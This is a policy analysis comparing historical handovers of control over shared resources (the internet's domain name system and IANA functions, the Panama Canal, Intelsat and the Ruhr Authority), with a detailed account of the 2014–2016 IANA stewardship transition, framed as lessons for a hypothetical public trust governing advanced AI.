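# Handing over control of a technology: the domain name system, the Panama Canal, Intelsat and the Ruhr, and what they suggest for an AI trust

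## What is being handed over, and to whom?

Governments have sometimes controlled a technology or a strategic resource on behalf of a wider group of people and later given up that control. The United States gave the Panama Canal to Panama at the end of 1999, and in 2016 it gave up its oversight of the internet's domain name system, the directory that turns a name such as gao.gov into the number that computers use to find a website. In 2001 the member states of Intelsat, an intergovernmental organization that ran a worldwide network of communications satellites, turned it into a private company. In 1952 the European Coal and Steel Community replaced the International Authority for the Ruhr, through which six governments had controlled the output of West Germany's main coal and steel district. Anyone who set up an "AI trust", a body that would control advanced AI for the public until it could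 pass that control on, would have to plan a similar handover.

### Stewards, owners and regulators

A steward controls a resource on behalf of others and must account to them for how it does so. An owner has no such duty and may use a thing for their own benefit, keep other people away from it and sell it, which is why lawyers describe property as a "bundle of rights".

The difference mattered in 2016, when four members of Congress asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, whether the Commerce Department was about to give away federal property, which the Constitution forbids an agency to do without authority from Congress. The main asset was the root zone, the master list of the internet's top-level domains, such as .org and .fr. GAO's *Department of Commerce--Property Implications of Proposed Transition of U.S. Government Oversight* (2016) concluded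 that the root zone was probably not government property, because its contents are public and nobody appears to have a right to its exclusive possession or use. The government did own a few minor items, including a service mark, some paper reports and the right to have its contractors finish their contracts.

Yet the government had real power over the list. ICANN, the California nonprofit that coordinates the domain name system, forwarded every requested change to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department. NTIA checked that ICANN had followed the agreed procedures, without judging the merits of the request, and then authorized Verisign, the company that maintained the list, to make the change. NTIA and the internet groups involved called this role "stewardship" and an "accountability backstop". GAO found that it involved almost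 no property, but acknowledged that the United States would be surrendering a role it had played in some form for nearly fifty years.

A regulator writes and enforces rules for a business that somebody else runs. It can punish the operator, but it does not make the everyday decisions. A steward holds the resource itself or has the final say over it. The Ruhr Authority is close to the line between the two. It owned no mines. A 1948 negotiating paper from the files of the U.S. State Department proposed that the agency divide the Ruhr's coal, coke and steel between German consumption and export, which looks a lot like regulation. The Authority's stated purpose brings it nearer to stewardship. Under the preamble to the *Agreement for an International Authority for the Ruhr* (1949), the district's resources were to serve peace and never again aggression, and other countries were to have equitable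 access to products that Germany had previously controlled alone. It is doubtful that the Authority also acted on behalf of the Germans. The 1948 paper gave Germany three of the fifteen votes, but the occupying powers were to cast them.

The label "steward" also needs qualifying for Panama, because the United States ran the canal much as an owner would for most of the twentieth century. The label fits best from October 1979, when a treaty obliging the United States to leave came into force.

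### The four cases

| Case | Old steward | Thing controlled | Successor | Dates | Legal instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain name system | US Commerce Department, through NTIA | Approval of changes to the root zone, and the contract for running it | ICANN | Plan announced March 2014; complete 1 October 2016 | Expiry of the contract between NTIA and ICANN |
| Panama Canal | United States | The canal and its operation | Panama | Treaties signed September 1977, in force October 1979; complete 31 December 1999 | Panama Canal Treaty and Neutrality Treaty |
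| Intelsat | Treaty organization of member states | A worldwide satellite network | Intelsat, Ltd., a private company | July 2001 | Amendments to the Intelsat treaty |
| The Ruhr | International Authority for the Ruhr | Division of coal, coke and steel between German use and export | European Coal and Steel Community | Authority agreed April 1949; Community's treaty signed April 1951, in force July 1952 | The Community's treaty, with a separate agreement ending the Authority |

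The handovers differed greatly in what they transferred. Panama received locks, dams and land. ICANN received almost nothing, because it was already doing the work under contract, but it no longer needed NTIA's approval. In *Stewardship of IANA Functions Transitions to Global Internet Community*, Jett (2016) announced on ICANN's behalf that internet users would see no difference. The IANA functions consist of maintaining the central registries of the root zone, internet addresses and protocol numbers. An ICANN affiliate, Public Technical Identifiers, has performed them since October 2016, according to Digital Watch's *IANA stewardship transition* (2016). In the Ruhr, the old Authority's functions ended, and the new body began with different and much wider ones.

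### Four ways to hand over

NTIA, the steward of the domain name system, gave up that role when it judged that its conditions had been met. In March 2014 it asked ICANN to gather a proposal from the multistakeholder community, meaning the companies, technical experts, civil society groups and governments that run the system jointly with none of them formally in charge. The proposal needed broad support in that community. It also had to strengthen the multistakeholder model, keep the system secure and stable, satisfy the customers of the IANA functions and keep the internet open. NTIA said it would refuse any plan that put a government or an intergovernmental organization in its place. This method lets a steward reject a bad successor, but it also lets the steward decide when to leave, so the date can slip. NTIA's contract with ICANN was due to expire in September 2015 but ran until September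 2016. GAO reported that even then NTIA had the option of extending it.

A fixed date carries the opposite risk, that control may pass to a successor that isn't ready. The United States agreed in 1977 to leave the canal by the end of 1999, whether or not it approved of its successor by then. Preparation therefore had to happen before the handover, and a joint commission of five Americans and four Panamanians supervised the canal for those twenty years.

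Intelsat's members converted the organization into a company. Each state had named a telecommunications operator, known as a Signatory, to invest and vote in the organization, and at the conversion the Signatories became shareholders in the company. Nobody had to search for a successor, since the company took over the organization's satellites and staff. But shareholders can later sell their shares, possibly to buyers whom no member state chose and who never promised anything to the public. Intelsat's members left a small treaty organization in place to supervise the company's promises, and other conversions could use a similar residual body.

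In the Ruhr, governments replaced an Authority that controlled one country with a Community that bound all its members. The *Treaty Establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* of 1951 placed the coal and steel of six states, including West Germany, under common institutions. France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg belonged to both bodies, so they accepted controls on themselves. Britain and the United States, also members of the Authority, stayed outside the Community, and Italy joined it as a newcomer. The Authority's six governments agreed to sign its termination as soon as the new treaty was in force, which avoided a gap between the two.

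Real handovers mix these methods to some degree. NTIA's conditions worked alongside a contract with an expiry date, and Panama accepted a lasting duty of neutrality as well as a timetable. The state may also keep a role after a private body takes over. Genschel and Zangl (2008), in *Transformations of the state*, argue that non-state actors still depend on states for resources they need to exercise authority effectively and legitimately, so the state has gone from "monopolist" to "manager" of political authority. This argument is relevant to ICANN, which remained private, and Intelsat, which became private, whereas the successor in Panama was a state and the one in the Ruhr was created by states. The claim still needs checking for ICANN and Intelsat, because a government may lack the legal means or the interest to manage a successor.

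### What accountability means

Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, define accountability fairly strictly. Some people must have a right to hold the powerful to a set of standards, judge whether they have met them, and impose sanctions if they have not. Both sides must also accept the standards and each other's roles as legitimate. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes much the same relationship from the side of the person who must explain and justify their conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the person may face consequences.

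Grant and Keohane's definition of accountability excludes many limits on power. A state that yields to the threat of force is constrained without being accountable. The same is true of a president whose plans need another institution's cooperation, because a veto stops an act beforehand, whereas accountability works after the fact. Their example of accountability in the US Constitution is impeachment, which comes after the president has acted, though fear of it may restrain a president in advance.

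Grant and Keohane find two views in political theory of who has the right to judge those who hold power. Under "delegation" the right belongs to those who entrusted the power, and under "participation" to those whom the power affects. Voters in a national election are both, but internationally the two groups often differ. The World Bank, for instance, answers to the governments that fund it, while its critics say it should answer to the poor people its projects affect. Grant and Keohane point out that if being affected were enough, everyone who buys gasoline would be entitled to a say in the deliberations of OPEC, the oil producers' organization. The root zone has the same problem, since it affects everyone who uses the internet.

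Power can be delegated to agents, who must do what their principals want, or to trustees, who use their own discretion. A trustee can defend an unpopular decision by showing that it was within the powers of the office and served the purpose of the trust. The trustee role fits a steward well, but it makes a steward harder to judge than an employee who has disobeyed an order.

Grant and Keohane list seven accountability mechanisms that operate in world politics. Four rely mainly on delegation. Superiors can discipline their subordinates (hierarchical), states can restrain an organization or remove its head (supervisory), funders can cut its budget (fiscal), and courts can penalize it (legal). The other three involve participation. Investors and customers withhold their money (market), fellow organizations withdraw their support (peer), and a wider public thinks less of the offender (reputational).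 A handover can remove some of these mechanisms and introduce others. When Intelsat became a company, its member states lost much of their supervisory power, and investors gained influence over it.

Accountability also covers different expectations, which *Pathologies of Accountability* (Koppell 2005) sorts into five. An organization may be accountable in the sense that it discloses what it does (transparency), faces consequences (liability), obeys those in charge (controllability), follows the rules (responsibility) or meets people's needs and demands (responsiveness). Koppell's case study is ICANN in its first four years, when critics held it to several of these standards at once. The standards conflicted, and ICANN suffered from what he calls "multiple accountabilities disorder". On this view, a successor that tries to satisfy everyone may end up serving them all badly.

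### The accountability test

The definitions reduce to four questions that can be put to any steward or successor:

1. Who must be informed?
2. Who can remove the controllers?
3. Who can block or overturn a decision?
4. Who receives the money?

The question about information comes first because people cannot judge conduct they cannot see. Removal is the most straightforward sanction. Blocking a decision is, strictly, one of Grant and Keohane's checks, but it belongs in the test because people whom a decision would harm may care more about stopping it than about punishing someone afterwards. Money matters because it can be used to put pressure on the controllers, through the budget or the share price, and because it is a clue to whose interests they are likely to serve.

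The questions also help us avoid mistaking consultation for power. In *ICANN, Inc.*, Mueller (2009) distinguishes four ways to hold an organization accountable: voting for its leaders, leaving for a competitor, appealing to an independent authority, and voicing an opinion. He considers voice the weakest unless one of the others backs it up. He argues that ICANN gained legitimacy by giving the public many chances to comment, while its board remained free to ignore what people said. Mueller is a critic, and he was writing when ICANN was still under contract to NTIA, before the 2016 reforms, but the distinction holds generally.

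In a school that a benefactor founded and a board of trustees runs, parents can be well informed but nearly powerless. The trustees must file accounts with a charity regulator, and they send reports to parents. Fees and donations stay in the school. The trustees choose their own successors, and only a court or the regulator can dismiss them, usually for misconduct. Parents who merely dislike a decision can complain or move their child. The founding deed gives them some protection, because a court can overturn a decision that breaches it.

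Now suppose the trustees sell the school to a company. Shareholders receive the accounts, elect the directors and take the profits. Parents still get their reports and can still leave, so they may notice very little, and the sale would look harmless if judged by transparency alone. But unless the trustees wrote the school's purpose into the sale, courts will no longer enforce that purpose.

The test lacks a standard of good conduct, which has to come from each body's founding documents, and it includes no question about whether users can leave. The option to leave matters less here than for a school, because the users of all four resources had few alternatives.

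### Why compare a canal with a list of domain names?

The Panama Canal and the Ruhr belong beside the domain name system and the satellites because each steward controlled something that many outsiders needed and could not easily replace. The canal is infrastructure and the Ruhr was an industrial district. Neither is an information technology, and nobody can copy a lock or a coal seam as they can copy a file. A ship that cannot use the canal can sail round South America, at great expense. GAO noted that nothing prevents computer users from ignoring the internet's common standards, but those who do risk losing contact with everybody who follows them.

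Negotiators in these cases therefore asked for similar promises. Under the *Treaty concerning the Permanent Neutrality and Operation of the Panama Canal* (1977), Panama must keep the canal open to the vessels of all nations in peace and war. The Ruhr agreement's preamble called for equitable access to coal, coke and steel, and NTIA made the openness of the internet a condition of giving up its oversight of the domain name system.

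Geography limits the comparison, though, because the canal runs through Panama and the coal lay under West Germany. Each resource therefore had an obvious claimant, however long its stewards took to accept the claim. The root zone had no obvious claimant, so before the US government could hand it to a global community, somebody had to work out who belonged to that community and how it could exercise control.

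## Why did the United States take eighteen years to give up the domain name system?

In the internet's early decades, hardly anyone needed to ask who belonged to its community, because a fairly small group of researchers used the network and one of them, Jon Postel, kept its lists. He took on the job as a graduate student at the University of California, Los Angeles, under a contract for ARPANET, the Defense Department research network that grew into the internet. He kept the job after he moved to the University of Southern California, and people came to call the work the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority, or IANA. There was no chartered office behind the name. NTIA's *Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1998), the policy statement usually known as the White Paper, described IANA as "a function more than an entity".

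This informal system worked until domain names became valuable. From 1993 the company Network Solutions registered names under .com, .net and .org through an agreement with the National Science Foundation, and in 1995 the foundation let it charge for them. Critics objected to the company's monopoly, and trademark owners fought people who had registered their brands. According to GAO's *Department of Commerce* (2000), Network Solutions invoked its dispute policy 166 times between late July and the end of 1995, and 905 times in 1997. Postel proposed up to fifty new registries to compete with the company, but many engineers objected. A committee that IANA helped to organize then drafted another plan, and critics complained that engineers had dominated it. In *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us About the Future* (Hendrix, 2025), Mueller said that very capable computer scientists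 had ended up making policy about markets, regulation and trademarks.

### A deadline with a condition attached

President Clinton directed the Commerce Department in July 1997 to privatize the domain name system. In the White Paper, published the following June, NTIA invited companies, engineers and users to form a nonprofit corporation, and said the government would then sign an agreement with it. Four principles were to guide the new system: stability, competition, private coordination from the bottom up, and representation of the internet's users. Governments could advise the corporation but not manage names and addresses.

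In an earlier draft, NTIA proposed to end the government's oversight "in no event later than September 30, 2000", and many commenters wanted a faster timetable. In the final version, the White Paper, NTIA said that it would prefer to finish before 2000. It kept 30 September 2000 as an "outside" date, but only "to the extent that the new corporation is established and operationally stable". This condition turned out to matter more than the date, because the Commerce Department would decide whether the corporation had met it. The White Paper was also a statement of policy without the force of law, so probably no one outside the government could have enforced the deadline. Becky Burr, who presented the plan for NTIA, admitted that the timetable was "aggressive".

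Postel submitted the founding documents of ICANN in October 1998, and the department received four rival proposals. According to ICANN, Postel was mainly responsible for choosing its interim board, after inviting suggestions from the internet community. Department officials told GAO they took no part in the selection. Mueller remembers the process as somewhat secret and arbitrary, and says people immediately asked how the new board would be accountable.

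Commerce chose ICANN anyway, and on 25 November 1998 the two signed a memorandum of understanding. ICANN agreed to design and test the procedures a private manager would need, and Commerce kept the right to decide when ICANN was ready to take over. They then extended or replaced the memorandum six times, as NTIA's *DOC/ICANN Agreements* records.

| Date | Agreement | Due to end |
|---|---|---|
| November 1998 | Memorandum of understanding | September 2000 |
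| September 2000 | Amendment 2 | Within a year |
| September 2001 | Amendment 4 | September 2002 |
| September 2002 | Amendment 5 | September 2003 |
| September 2003 | Amendment 6 | September 2006 |
| September 2006 | Joint Project Agreement | September 2009 |
| September 2009 | Affirmation of Commitments | Either side could withdraw at any time |

### Was ICANN ready?

When the original deadline arrived, ICANN (2000) announced an extension of up to a year, saying the parties needed the time to complete the privatization. Six months later, eWeek's *ICANN Tethered* found no sign that the government had made plans to leave.

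There were good reasons to doubt that ICANN was ready. *Internet Management* (Guerrero 2002), GAO's testimony to a Senate subcommittee, assessed ICANN's progress on the tasks in the memorandum. ICANN had done well on competition. Network Solutions had been the only company registering names under .com, .net and .org, but by early 2001 ICANN had certified more than 180 registrars, and the price of a name had fallen from $50 a year to $10 or less. But ICANN was behind schedule on security and stability. It had signed no agreement with any operator of the root servers, the thirteen computers at the center of the system, and it had agreements with only two operators of the roughly 240 country-code domains, such as .us. Earlier in 2002, ICANN's own president had concluded that it would fail in its mission without fundamental reform.

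Guerrero also criticized the Commerce Department for supervising ICANN mainly through informal conversations, which left the public knowing little about the transition. The department had published no written assessment of ICANN's progress since mid-1999. Shortly before ICANN's president announced that his organization was in serious trouble, department officials told GAO that the project had made substantial progress.

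The department's demands became more specific over the next two years. When it extended the agreement in 2002, it called itself "the steward of critical elements of the DNS" (the domain name system) (Department of Commerce, 2002). In 2003 it gave ICANN three more years and a list of milestones (Department of Commerce, *Statement Regarding Extension of MOU with ICANN*). ICANN had to write a strategic plan by the end of that year and, by June 2004, a contingency plan in case bankruptcy or a natural disaster interrupted its work. It also had to keep developing ways to hold itself accountable. The department expected three years to be enough. CircleID reported that ICANN's president, Paul Twomey, was pleased to have "three years to get the job done".

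Three years later the department extended the arrangement again, after a review that drew more than 700 contributions from companies, trade associations, foreign governments and others (Redmond Channel Partner, *US Extends ICAAN Agreement 3 Years*, 2006). The new Joint Project Agreement included a review at the halfway point. In 2009 the two sides let that agreement lapse and signed the Affirmation of Commitments, a voluntary agreement under which both accepted scrutiny by review boards. The Commerce Department could no longer set tasks for ICANN and judge whether it had completed them.

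### Two levers

The Commerce Department had two ways to influence ICANN. The memorandum and its successors let it shape what kind of organization ICANN became. It could also block some of ICANN's decisions. For example, under the Department of Commerce's *Amendment 1* of November 1999, ICANN could not change its agreement with Network Solutions over .com, .net and .org without the department's approval.

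The other lever was the IANA contract, under which ICANN did the technical work that Postel had once done. This contract gave NTIA its power over changes to the root zone. A related agreement with Network Solutions, and later with Verisign, put the master copy of the root zone under the department's direction. The department could also, in principle, give the IANA work to someone else, but in 2006 it awarded the contract to ICANN without competition. NTIA held a tender for the next contract but cancelled it in 2012, saying that no bid met its requirements. ICANN won the contract later that year.

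The department could give up one means of control and keep the other, and it treated them differently from the beginning. In July 2000, less than three months before the White Paper's final deadline, GAO reported that the department had no plans to transfer control of the authoritative root server, the computer that held the master copy of the root zone. In 2005 NTIA announced that it would go on overseeing changes to the root. *The US Department of Commerce, the DNS Root, and ICANN*, a commentary on CircleID, interpreted the short, carefully worded announcement as more a threat to ICANN than a grab for power.

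*US Government On Internet Control* (Ermert, 2006) reported that John Kneuer, then the acting head of NTIA, told a public hearing in July 2006 that the United States did not want to keep all its historic roles and was committed to private management of names such as those in .com. But he said it would keep its control over changes to the root zone, which he called "distinct". On another occasion, people around ICANN came to expect ICANN to take over management of the root zone from Verisign. NTIA wrote to deny that it was discussing such a change, according to CircleID's *Can ICANN Manage the DNS Root Zone by Itself?*.

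There were two delays. The government took eleven years to stop supervising ICANN as an organization, nine years longer than planned, and another seven to give up its power to approve changes to the root zone. ICANN's poor state around 2002 helps explain the first delay. It is a weaker explanation for the second, because the department had said it would keep control of the root even while it was preparing ICANN for independence.

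NTIA hardly seems to have needed the power it was so reluctant to give up. It never refused a change that ICANN requested, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Internet Governance*. The internet community valued the contract as insurance, because the US government could step in if ICANN went bankrupt, failed to do its job or fell under the control of a single group. The contract also cost the government little. GAO found that the department had spent just under $250,000 on its dealings with ICANN between October 1998 and April 2000.

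### The elected board that ICANN abolished

ICANN could have reduced the need for this insurance by giving somebody else the power to remove its directors. The Commerce Department pressed it to do so in 1998, citing public comments that ICANN was unlikely to represent the internet's users without an open membership. ICANN's board amended its bylaws to give itself an "unconditional mandate" to create a membership that would elect some of the directors. Internet users were to elect nine of the nineteen directors, technical and industry bodies would choose another nine, and ICANN's president would hold the last seat.

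In March 2000 the board concluded that there was no consensus on how to run such elections, and settled for five elected seats, one for each region of the world. About 34,000 people voted online that October. The winners included open critics of ICANN such as Karl Auerbach and Andy Müller-Maguhn, a member of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. Four of the original appointed directors kept their seats. Mueller says that the rest of the board shut the critics out of its decisions, and that ICANN eventually abolished the elections. By 2003 new directors came through a nominating process, and users had only an advisory committee. Ermert reported in 2006 that the committee admitted users only through consumer and civil rights groups.

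ICANN had some grounds for caution. Thirty-four thousand voters were a tiny fraction of the world's internet users, and an organized group might have captured a vote that small. Mueller, who had argued for elections, concedes that it was not entirely unreasonable for ICANN's lawyers to want to protect it from disruption, though he thinks they took this to an extreme.

ICANN did poorly on the accountability test once the elections ended. Users could learn about ICANN and comment on its plans, but they could no longer remove any of its directors. Only the Commerce Department had real leverage over ICANN, and it did not object to the loss of the elected seats. In its 2003 statement, the department listed the new nominating process among ICANN's achievements.

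### How doubt about ICANN and US control sustained each other

Mueller argues that the United States and ICANN were stuck, according to an announcement of his book *Declaring Independence in Cyberspace* by the Internet Governance Project, the research and advocacy group he runs. The government's refusal to give up control compromised the original vision of an internet independent of states, but it refused partly because of ICANN's early instability and lack of accountability. Mueller says the government concluded that it was the real authority and could not give up control yet.

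Other governments then objected to the US role. The United States had told them that states should not run the domain name system, yet it had the final say over the system itself. They took the complaint to the World Summit on the Information Society, which the United Nations held in two phases, in 2003 and 2005. The summit's 2003 declaration called for the international management of the internet to be "multilateral, transparent and democratic", and in UN usage "multilateral" normally means that states decide together. The governments also agreed that the existing arrangements "have worked effectively", and *The crucial and contested global public good* infers from this that the main dispute was not about the tasks ICANN performed. The summit ended without settling who should be in charge.

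The summit gave Americans a new reason to keep control. At the 2006 hearing, most panelists opposed full independence for ICANN. Tim Ruiz of GoDaddy, a company that sells domain names, feared that the United Nations might take over an independent ICANN before it was mature enough to resist. David McGuire of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, warned that without US backing the next such summit might end differently. Bill Graham, a Canadian official, wanted ICANN's board to publish minutes and reasons for its decisions, and the community to be able to hold it to account. But the Internet Society and the bodies that allocate internet addresses argued for independence.

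Burr, by then a lawyer in private practice, proposed that sixteen governments jointly monitor changes to the root zone. This would have ended the exclusive power of the United States without leaving ICANN unsupervised, but the US government kept that power.

US control may also have made ICANN less accountable, though this is harder to establish. ICANN could keep its position by satisfying one department instead of a large and quarrelsome public. Guerrero found that the department supervised ICANN informally, and the department accepted the end of elections, which are both consistent with this explanation. But ICANN's lawyers and many of its supporters had their own reasons to resist elected directors, and might have done so even without the government's backing.

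### What changed between 2012 and 2014

In December 2012 the members of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, met in Dubai to revise a treaty on international telecommunications. Other governments attacked the United States for championing the multistakeholder model while it alone held the contract with ICANN. Mueller says that "somehow" the Obama administration became convinced that the best answer was to do what the government had promised in 1998.

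Then, in June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor, had leaked about the US National Security Agency's surveillance programs. Mueller notes that control of ICANN had nothing to do with the surveillance, but he thinks it was not entirely unfair to link the two politically, because both seemed to show that the United States dominated the internet and might abuse its position. The disclosures had conflicting effects on the debate. Some governments wanted more national control over the internet within their borders, while the idea that the United States should leave ICANN became much more popular among governments and civil society groups.

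Brazil and the European governments pressed for a US exit. In Mueller's paraphrase, Brazil believed in the sovereignty of states, but if the United States wanted an institution without a government in charge, its own government should get out too. In October 2013 the technical organizations that coordinate the internet called for ICANN and the IANA functions to become global faster, with all governments and other stakeholders participating "on an equal footing". The US government could reject a proposal from a rival state as an attempt to take over the internet, but this demand was harder to dismiss because it came from the engineers whose cooperation the government relied on, and whose way of running things it said it wanted to protect.

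On 14 March 2014, NTIA announced that it would leave if certain conditions were met. The following month, Brazil hosted NETmundial, a conference in São Paulo on the future of internet governance. Governments, business and civil society lined up separately for the microphone and took turns speaking. Mueller regards the conference as the high point of the multistakeholder idea. It came too late to cause the announcement, though the US government knew the meeting was coming and had a reason to arrive with something to offer. The conference probably had more influence on the discussion of how the transition should work.

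The effects of the Dubai conference and the Snowden documents are also hard to separate. Mueller says the government changed its mind before the disclosures, and he treats them as additional pressure. But the government made no public move until nine months after the first documents appeared, so the public dates fit equally well with the view that the disclosures were decisive. Mueller's account rests on his knowledge as a participant, and he supported the transition.

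### Do the explanations fit the dates?

Mueller attributes the delay both to ICANN's unreadiness and to the government's unwillingness to give up control. The dates suggest that unwillingness mattered more, at least for the root zone. Mueller says distrust of ICANN was one of the main reasons the United States had kept control, but ICANN had still not solved its accountability problem in 2014. If the government had only been waiting for a trustworthy successor, it should have waited longer. Instead, the Commerce Department decided to leave and used its departure to obtain reforms, which Mueller says included a complete overhaul of ICANN's bylaws. It could have done this years earlier, so ICANN's defects cannot fully explain the delay.

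Becker (2019), in *When public principals give up control over private agents*, asks why a government would give up both a source of power and its ability to hold a private body to account. The question comes from principal-agent theory, which studies how those who delegate a task control those who carry it out. Becker argues that a government has an incentive to leave control with private parties when powerful outside states are challenging its contract with the private body and that body is unlikely to change policy much once it is free.

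The contract was already being challenged by the time of the World Summit, and in 2005 the United States responded by announcing that it would keep its role. Becker's theory can accommodate this, because his other condition was missing. The government had little assurance then about what an independent ICANN would do. But the reforms that reduced this risk came after the government announced the transition in March 2014. Becker therefore better explains why the government was willing to complete the transition in 2016 than why it announced one when it did. To explain the announcement, we have to add that the government expected to get the reforms, or that the pressure had become much stronger by 2013. Both seem likely, but both are hard to measure.

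In *Multistakeholder Regulation and the Future of the Internet*, the legal scholar Raustiala (2023) argues that the US government delegated its power over the domain name system in 1998 but abdicated it in 2016. In 1998 it kept final control, because it gave ICANN tasks under agreements that it could change or end. In 2016 it irrevocably gave its authority to a body that was not a state. Raustiala thinks it did so to keep the internet out of the hands of multilateral organizations such as the International Telecommunication Union, when authoritarian governments were often leading the campaign for multilateral control.

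This explains very well why the government left the system to ICANN instead of sharing control with other states, as Burr had suggested. On its own it does not explain the timing, because the United States had wanted to keep intergovernmental organizations out since the White Paper, and that aim changed little over the eighteen years. Its opinion about how to do that seems to have changed. At the 2006 hearing, speakers defended US oversight as a shield against the United Nations. By the end of 2012, US oversight had become other governments' best argument for putting the United Nations in charge, so the contract that had once served the US aim had begun to work against it.

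Two other explanations account for less of the delay. Taylor (2017), in *ICANN See Clearly Now*, an undergraduate thesis, emphasizes path dependence, people's tendency to keep an institution because they have already invested in it and know how it works. This helps to explain why ICANN survived repeated attempts to replace it, but familiarity with ICANN gave the United States a reason to stay involved as well as a reason to choose ICANN as its successor. Legal doubt does not explain much of the delay either. GAO warned in 2000 that the Commerce Department might lack the authority to transfer control of the authoritative root server if the transfer included government property, but the department had not examined the question because it had no plans to make the transfer.

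If Raustiala is right that this was an abdication rather than a delegation, the government could not make corrections later, so it had to secure its safeguards before it gave up control. NTIA's strongest means of getting them was the threat to keep the IANA contract, and it would lose that threat when the contract expired.

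## How did the 2014–2016 IANA transition work?

NTIA used the contract as a bargaining tool by publishing its terms for the transition in March 2014, before anyone had written a plan. The plan needed broad community support, had to meet four criteria and could not replace NTIA with a government-led or intergovernmental organization.

The criteria were very general, so NTIA later explained what it expected under each. In NTIA's *IANA Stewardship Transition Proposal Assessment Report* (2016) they come to roughly this:

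1. Support the multistakeholder model. The drafting had to be open and bottom-up, and changes to the IANA databases had to follow policies that their users had accepted.
2. Keep the system secure and stable. The plan had to avoid any single point of failure or capture, and the services had to be able to withstand attacks and recover from them.
3. Satisfy the customers of the IANA functions. They needed clear service levels and audits, and the people who made policy had to remain separate from the people who carried it out.
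4. Keep the internet open. Whoever ran the system had to do so neutrally, so that nobody could use it to interfere with free expression.

NTIA's criteria did not require that anyone be able to remove ICANN's directors or overrule them. The second criterion covered accountability, but only in performing the IANA functions. ICANN therefore started a separate process to work out who would hold it to account once the contract was gone. NTIA in effect made finishing this process a fifth condition. According to the Congressional Research Service, NTIA's head, Lawrence Strickling, told a Senate committee in February 2015 that the two processes were "directly linked" and that both had to finish before any transition.

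### Three communities, three plans

A coordination group of thirty people, representing thirteen communities, took charge of the proposal in July 2014. It left the drafting to the three communities that used the IANA functions directly, asking each for a separate plan. The names community consisted of the groups that make policy within ICANN. The numbers community was organized around the five Regional Internet Registries, nonprofits that distribute internet addresses in their parts of the world. The protocol parameters community was the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body of engineers who write the internet's technical standards. Protocol parameters are codes that all computers must interpret the same way, such as the number that identifies a connection as web traffic.

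The IANA Stewardship Transition Coordination Group's *Proposal to Transition the Stewardship of the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority* (2015), a draft of the combined plan, explains why the planning was divided among three communities. Each had made policy for its own functions for decades and had its own dealings with ICANN as the operator. The division also let a community with a simple problem agree on a plan without waiting for one with a hard problem.

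The numbers and protocol communities finished in January 2015, but the names community missed the deadline. The Congressional Research Service suggests that this was because the first two already had agreements with ICANN that did not depend on NTIA. ICANN performed the names function only under its contract with the US government, so it was unclear who would be the other party to the contract if the government left.

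The group that worked on names had 19 appointed members and 115 other participants, and it considered two main models. In the external model, a new organization would hold the contract and supervise ICANN. This would have kept the supervisor separate from the operator, but somebody would then have had to supervise the new organization. In the internal model, ICANN would take over the US government's role and submit to stronger checks, which avoided that problem by letting ICANN supervise its own work. The names community eventually combined the two, making ICANN the supervisor and a new ICANN subsidiary the operator.

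The coordination group combined the three plans into one document without rewriting them, then checked whether they worked together. It found one possible conflict. The numbers community wanted an organization other than the operator to hold the IANA trademarks and the iana.org domain name, presumably so that a future operator could take them over without a dispute. The other two plans did not cover this. The group decided that the plans were compatible as long as the other communities could accept this requirement.

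The group also noticed that Verisign, which maintained the master copy of the root zone, and ICANN each had an agreement with NTIA but none with each other about managing the root zone. Once NTIA withdrew, Verisign would have no obligation to act on ICANN's requests. The names community had also made its plan conditional on the results of the separate accountability process, so the group could not call the combined proposal complete until that process ended.

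ICANN sent the final proposal to NTIA on 10 March 2016. By NTIA's count, participants had spent more than 26,000 working hours on it, exchanged over 33,000 messages and held more than 600 meetings and calls. These totals do not show how many ordinary internet users took part.

### What happens when a country changes its servers

Suppose the organization that runs .fr, France's top-level domain, moves its records to new servers. The root zone lists the servers for every top-level domain, so somebody has to update the entries for .fr. Otherwise computers looking for .fr websites would still go to the old servers.

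| Step | Before October 2016 | Since October 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The manager of .fr asks ICANN to change the entries | The manager of .fr asks Public Technical Identifiers, ICANN's affiliate |
| Check | ICANN checks the request against the agreed policies | The affiliate does the same |
| Authorization | NTIA confirms that ICANN followed the procedures and authorizes the change | Nobody: this step disappeared |
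| Edit | Verisign changes the master copy of the root zone | Verisign changes the master copy on the affiliate's instructions |
| Publication | The operators of the root servers distribute the new version | The same |

The names community proposed dropping NTIA's authorization of root zone changes because it contributed little to security. NTIA agreed that its role was "limited and clerical in nature". The manager of .fr would therefore hardly notice the change. But a domain missing from the root zone is, for practical purposes, missing from the internet, and before 2016 the US government had to approve every other country's entry. Other governments objected to this power, even though NTIA had never used it to refuse a request.

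NTIA also had to approve changes to how the root zone was managed, and the names community kept this second check. A mistake in these changes could affect every domain at once, while an error in the entries for .fr would affect only domains ending in .fr. ICANN's board now approves such changes on the recommendation of a standing committee of technical experts and other stakeholders.

### What replaced the US contract

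The three communities had separate arrangements with ICANN. The Regional Internet Registries proposed a service agreement under which ICANN would maintain the central registry of internet addresses to an agreed standard. A review committee with members from each region would advise the registries on whether ICANN met that standard. The agreement would let the registries move the work to another operator.

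The IETF changed almost nothing, because it was happy with its existing arrangement with ICANN. The two had a memorandum of understanding, supplemented every year by an agreement on service levels. But the IETF asked ICANN to acknowledge three things: that the protocol registries were in the public domain, that ICANN would honor the duties in its US contract to help a successor take over, and that everyone would cooperate to minimize disruption if that happened. The second request preserved a useful part of the expiring contract.

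For names, ICANN created an affiliate, Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), and transferred its IANA staff to it. PTI's board would consist of ICANN staff and two independent directors. ICANN contracted with PTI for the service, much as NTIA had contracted with ICANN. A committee mostly of organizations that use the naming service would monitor PTI's performance, and teams drawn from the wider community would review it periodically, or sooner if something went wrong.

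These reviewers could recommend that ICANN end its contract with the affiliate and give the work to someone else if other remedies had failed. The coordination group argued that making the operator a subsidiary would keep ICANN's oversight independent of it. That seems optimistic, since ICANN staff sit on the affiliate's board. The arrangement is probably more useful as preparation for a possible separation, because the affiliate's staff and records are in a separate legal entity and would be easier to transfer than a department of ICANN.

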